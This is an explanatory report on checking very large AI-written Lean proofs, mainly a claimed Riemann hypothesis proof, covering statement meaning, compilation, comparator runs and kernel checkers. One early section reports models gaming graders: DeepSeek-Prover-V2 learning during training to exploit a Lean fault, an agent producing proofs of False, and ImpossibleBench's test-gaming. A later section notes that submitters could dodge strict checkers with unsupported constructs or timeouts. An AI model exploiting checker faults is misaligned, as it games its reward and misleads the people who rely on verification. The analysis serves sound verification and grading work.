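Large projects are also difficult to verify with other checkers. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and one project has more than 50 million. De Moura writes that the current way of exporting proofs to other checkers does not work at that scale. The Lean FRO is developing a more compact export format and a way to recheck projects incrementally.

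### Do models exploit the checker unprompted?

A model that gets credit for every accepted proof could, in principle, look for a fault in the checker instead of proving the theorem. According to a security advisory published by Openwall (2026), de Moura wrote after the false Collatz disproof, "This is going to keep happening," and added that AI systems are very good at exploiting such faults.

The events of 2026 support the claim about ability. Selsam's models found several faults, and an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two working proofs of `False`. But Selsam was deliberately looking for faults, and de Moura's account of the Collatz case does not describe what Kumar asked the model to do.

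Breitner wrote on December 3 that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky. He therefore calls the concern theoretical, although it was one of the reasons for writing con-leche.

A model can also learn to exploit a fault by accident, though Breitner may well be right about agents that set out to attack the kernel. In an earlier case, in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a proving model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for proofs that Lean accepted. A smaller version of the model learned to write incomplete proofs that Lean accepted because the version used for training had a fault outside the kernel. Nobody had asked the model to look for the fault, and it did not need a plan to deceive anyone, since training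 of this kind reinforces whatever the grader accepts.

*ImpossibleBench* showed that models have also gamed ordinary tests without being told to, so the small number of cases in Lean may partly reflect how hard its kernel is to fool. The precautions for grading a submission are the same whether a false proof comes from a deliberate attack, a habit learned in training or an honest mistake.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which include some Lean code. Buzzard argues that AI-written Lean code can provide important evidence, but only after someone has run further tests on it. He rejects the view that the papers with Lean code are certainly correct. He also rejects the opposite view, that Lean's verdicts are weak evidence because its kernel has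 had a soundness fault and may have more, and because models game their graders. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the further tests on OpenAI's papers.

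## The Riemann hypothesis proof: grading 17 million lines

On November 12, 2026, in the Xena post about OpenAI's mathematics papers, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

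The papers had given him reason to ask. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. A reader could easily assume that Lean had confirmed every paper that came with code. One of the 38 is in a paper about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, and its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more than that.

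Eight days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published Lean code and a four-page note, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half. Alpöge also had a prose version of over 250,000 pages, which he chose not to publish. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

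The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct and answered Buzzard's questions one by one in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Does the statement mean the Riemann hypothesis?

The zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers s with a real part above 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. Its zeros, the points where it equals 0, determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Some of them, the trivial zeros, are at the negative even numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. Mathlib's definition is as follows, with the conditions joined by ∧ and one variable renamed:

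```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,
    riemannZeta s = 0 ∧
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) ∧
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The definition covers every complex number s that meets the three conditions before the arrow, and requires the real part of s to be 1/2.

- `riemannZeta s = 0` limits the statement to zeros of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)` excludes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without this condition the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is −2.
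- `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where ζ has no value.

A reader also has to notice that `s.re` is a real number, so `1/2` means one half here. With natural numbers, Lean would round `1/2` down to 0.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis omitted the last condition, s ≠ 1. Every function in Lean needs a value at every point, so Mathlib's ζ has one at 1 too, about −0.977, which comes from the way the library constructs the function and has no mathematical significance. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if this artificial value had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean would have been trivially false. Since the value is not 0, the versions with and without the condition are equivalent, and Lean has checked a proof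 of this.

Loeffler and Stoll published the construction and the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in July 2025, more than a year before the proof. Alpöge therefore could not have adapted the statement to what Claude could prove, and experts had already had time to find mistakes in it. CLEVER's reference specifications received much less scrutiny.

Someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of ζ can instead read the statement of a simpler consequence of the theorem, Robin's inequality. It puts an upper limit on the sum of a whole number's divisors, without mentioning ζ or complex numbers, and has long been known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields Robin's inequality, and that the combined result passed a full comparator run.

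Few recent theorems have statements this easy to read. Buzzard's example is the Hodge conjecture, which needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib to state. Another is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalized with AI in October. The definitions behind its statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But this does not rule out a mistake that makes the theorem weaker, like the faults that let useless programs satisfy CLEVER's references.

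### The statements about Dirichlet L-functions

The release contains five theorems. Two state the Riemann hypothesis, once with Mathlib's definition and once in an equivalent form. The other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which multiply each term of the sum for ζ by a weight. The rule that assigns the weights is called a Dirichlet character, and it depends on the remainder after division by a number called the modulus. In an example from Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the modulus is 4 and the weight is 1 for remainder 1, −1 for remainder 3, and 0 for even numbers, which gives the sum 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. Dirichlet L-functions describe how primes are distributed among the possible remainders.

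Mathlib supplied the definition of these functions, but the release had to supply its own statements of the generalized hypothesis. With the same kind of changes to the notation, the main one is:

```lean
def DirichletLZerosOnLine : Prop :=
  ∀ (q : ℕ) [NeZero q] (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ q) (s : ℂ),
    DirichletCharacter.LFunction χ s = 0 ∧
    0 < s.re ∧ s.re < 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here q is the modulus, which must not be 0, and χ is the character. The statement covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Changing the first `<` to `≤` would make it false. With modulus 2, for example, the weights are 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, and the L-function equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ)·ζ(s). The first factor is 0 at every integer multiple of about 9.06i, and all these zeros have real part 0. Artificial Wasteland removes such conditions one at a time and proves in Lean what goes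 wrong without them.

An error of this kind could not have led Lean to accept a bad result, since nobody can prove a false statement. Writing `s.re < 0` instead of `s.re < 1` would be more dangerous. No number is both greater and less than 0, so the theorem would be vacuous, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

Fewer people have examined these statements than Mathlib's definition. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an explanation of why all five theorems mean what they should. Artificial Wasteland's analysis includes 32 small theorems about the wording, which Lean checked using only Mathlib. The joint statement, however, certifies only the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Naru News, the Lean groups had still certified nothing more on November 26. The three statements are short, and the hard definitions behind them come from Mathlib,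 so experts can check a good deal in a few days. The statements cover only Dirichlet L-functions, while mathematicians sometimes use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families.

### Does the code compile?

Checking most submissions takes seconds, but very large proofs can exceed an ordinary computer's memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not claim anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

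Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, was among the first to compile the Riemann proof. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files, which Lean calls modules, had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had also compiled the proof and obtained the same exported proof.

Malicious code in the release could have tampered with an ordinary build. Maier describes a second build in a sandbox, which produced exactly the same export as the first.

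Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a model from the family that had produced the proof also helped to check it. A skeptic can repeat the checks without the model, because Rubinstein published the scripts and Sutherland published the 62-gigabyte exported proof with instructions for running the checkers on it.

### Does the code prove that statement?

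To rule out a changed definition somewhere in the 175,187 files, members of the Lean community wrote a challenge file for comparator. The challenge file contains the five statements and imports only Mathlib.

Two programs compared the challenge with the release. Comparator's statement check passed, and con-leche, which Breitner had just written, confirmed all five theorems with a separate implementation of the comparison. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical, so nobody had altered the meaning of `riemannZeta` in the theorem.

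### Is the proof valid?

Some of the code uses tactics that skip the elaborator's usual checks, according to Maier, so the kernel is the only safeguard for those parts. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had reached the kernel by a similar route in July, which made the other checkers more important here. By 22:05 UTC on November 20, Sutherland had these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
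| Axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Replay of each module in Lean's kernel | All 175,187 accepted |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted after 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads |
| New version of con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | All 175,187 accepted, five of them only after a higher step limit |
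| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined |
| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read the files |
| Lean's default and paranoid kernels, on the exported proof | Still running |
| Comparator, full run | Still running |

None of the checkers rejected anything. Rubinstein repeated the compilation, the axiom check, the replay and the nanoda run on computers at the University of Waterloo, and by November 21 all four had passed.

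### Rejected, unsupported and timed out

The two programs that declined the proof did so because it contains a reflexive inductive type. In such a type, a member can be built from a function that returns members of the same type. An example is a tree in which a node has one branch for every natural number:

```lean
inductive WideTree
  | leaf : WideTree
  | node : (Nat → WideTree) → WideTree
```

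Lean allows these types, but the versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 could not handle the one in the proof and stopped with an exit code that means "declined". The newer con-leche supports the type and accepted the whole export. The proof had not changed, so the problem was in the older checker.

Declining was also the right response for a program like con-leche. Its correctness theorem guarantees that it never accepts a false proof, but not that it accepts every valid one, so a checker that declined everything would also satisfy the theorem.

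lean4lean stopped on five modules for a different reason. They contain steps that ask the checker to establish a fact by calculation, much as one might show that a number is prime by trying every possible divisor. Each step of the calculation is simple, but there can be a great many of them, and lean4lean gives up after a set number so that it does not run forever. When Sutherland raised the limit, all five modules passed.

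A grader should record these results separately from a rejection, because each calls for a different response.

| Result | What happened | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The checker found a step that breaks its rules | Examine that step, since either the proof is invalid or the checker has a bug |
| Unsupported | The checker cannot handle a construct or file format | Use a newer version or another checker |
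| Timed out | The checker reached its limit before it had a verdict | Raise the limit and run it again |

If a grader had used the versions of con-leche, con-ron and lean4lean supplied with Lean 4.36.0 and counted any result other than acceptance as a failure, it would have recorded three failures for a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Counting every result except a rejection as a pass would be worse. A dishonest submitter could keep the strictest checkers from rejecting a false proof by adding a construct they don't support or a calculation long enough to make them time out. It is safer to name in advance the checkers that must accept a proof, and to leave the grade undecided until they do.

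### The unfinished runs and a shorter proof

Lean's own kernels use only one processor thread, so they were far slower than nanoda or con-leche at checking the exported proof. The joint statement of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But Maier reports that on the morning of November 22 neither the default nor the paranoid kernel had finished checking it, and that comparator's kernel stages were also unfinished. The joint statement may refer to the replay, in which the official kernel had accepted every module from the compiled files. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the comparator run.

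A much shorter proof soon made those runs less important. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, with identical wording. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with the `--paranoid` option, and on November 26, after five hours, all six kernels had accepted it: Lean's default and paranoid kernels, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with it.

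The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, so identical wording does not guarantee identical meaning. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found no differences in the top-level definitions but some in the definitions they depend on, and that nobody had formally checked whether the versions are equivalent. A difference in meaning seems unlikely, because all 32 of Artificial Wasteland's theorems about the statements hold in both versions, including the one about the trivial zeros.

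### A checked proof that nobody could explain

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with AI models. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doubted the draft but did not take the AI reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. No kernel can check a proof written in ordinary language, so readers have to judge each objection as well as the proof.

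Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagrees. In the past, a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but now it can exist without that understanding, and Persiflage sees no sense in throwing away a proof because it is not yet understood.

Mathematicians began work on that at once. By November 22 Rubinstein had worked with three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the argument for ζ. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but doesn't prove any of them, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

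Once somebody writes out the complete Riemann hypothesis proof in prose, a reader will have to check that it is the same argument that Lean accepted. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had released both a written proof and a Lean proof, and the three researchers showed that the two do not correspond. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only Lean code.
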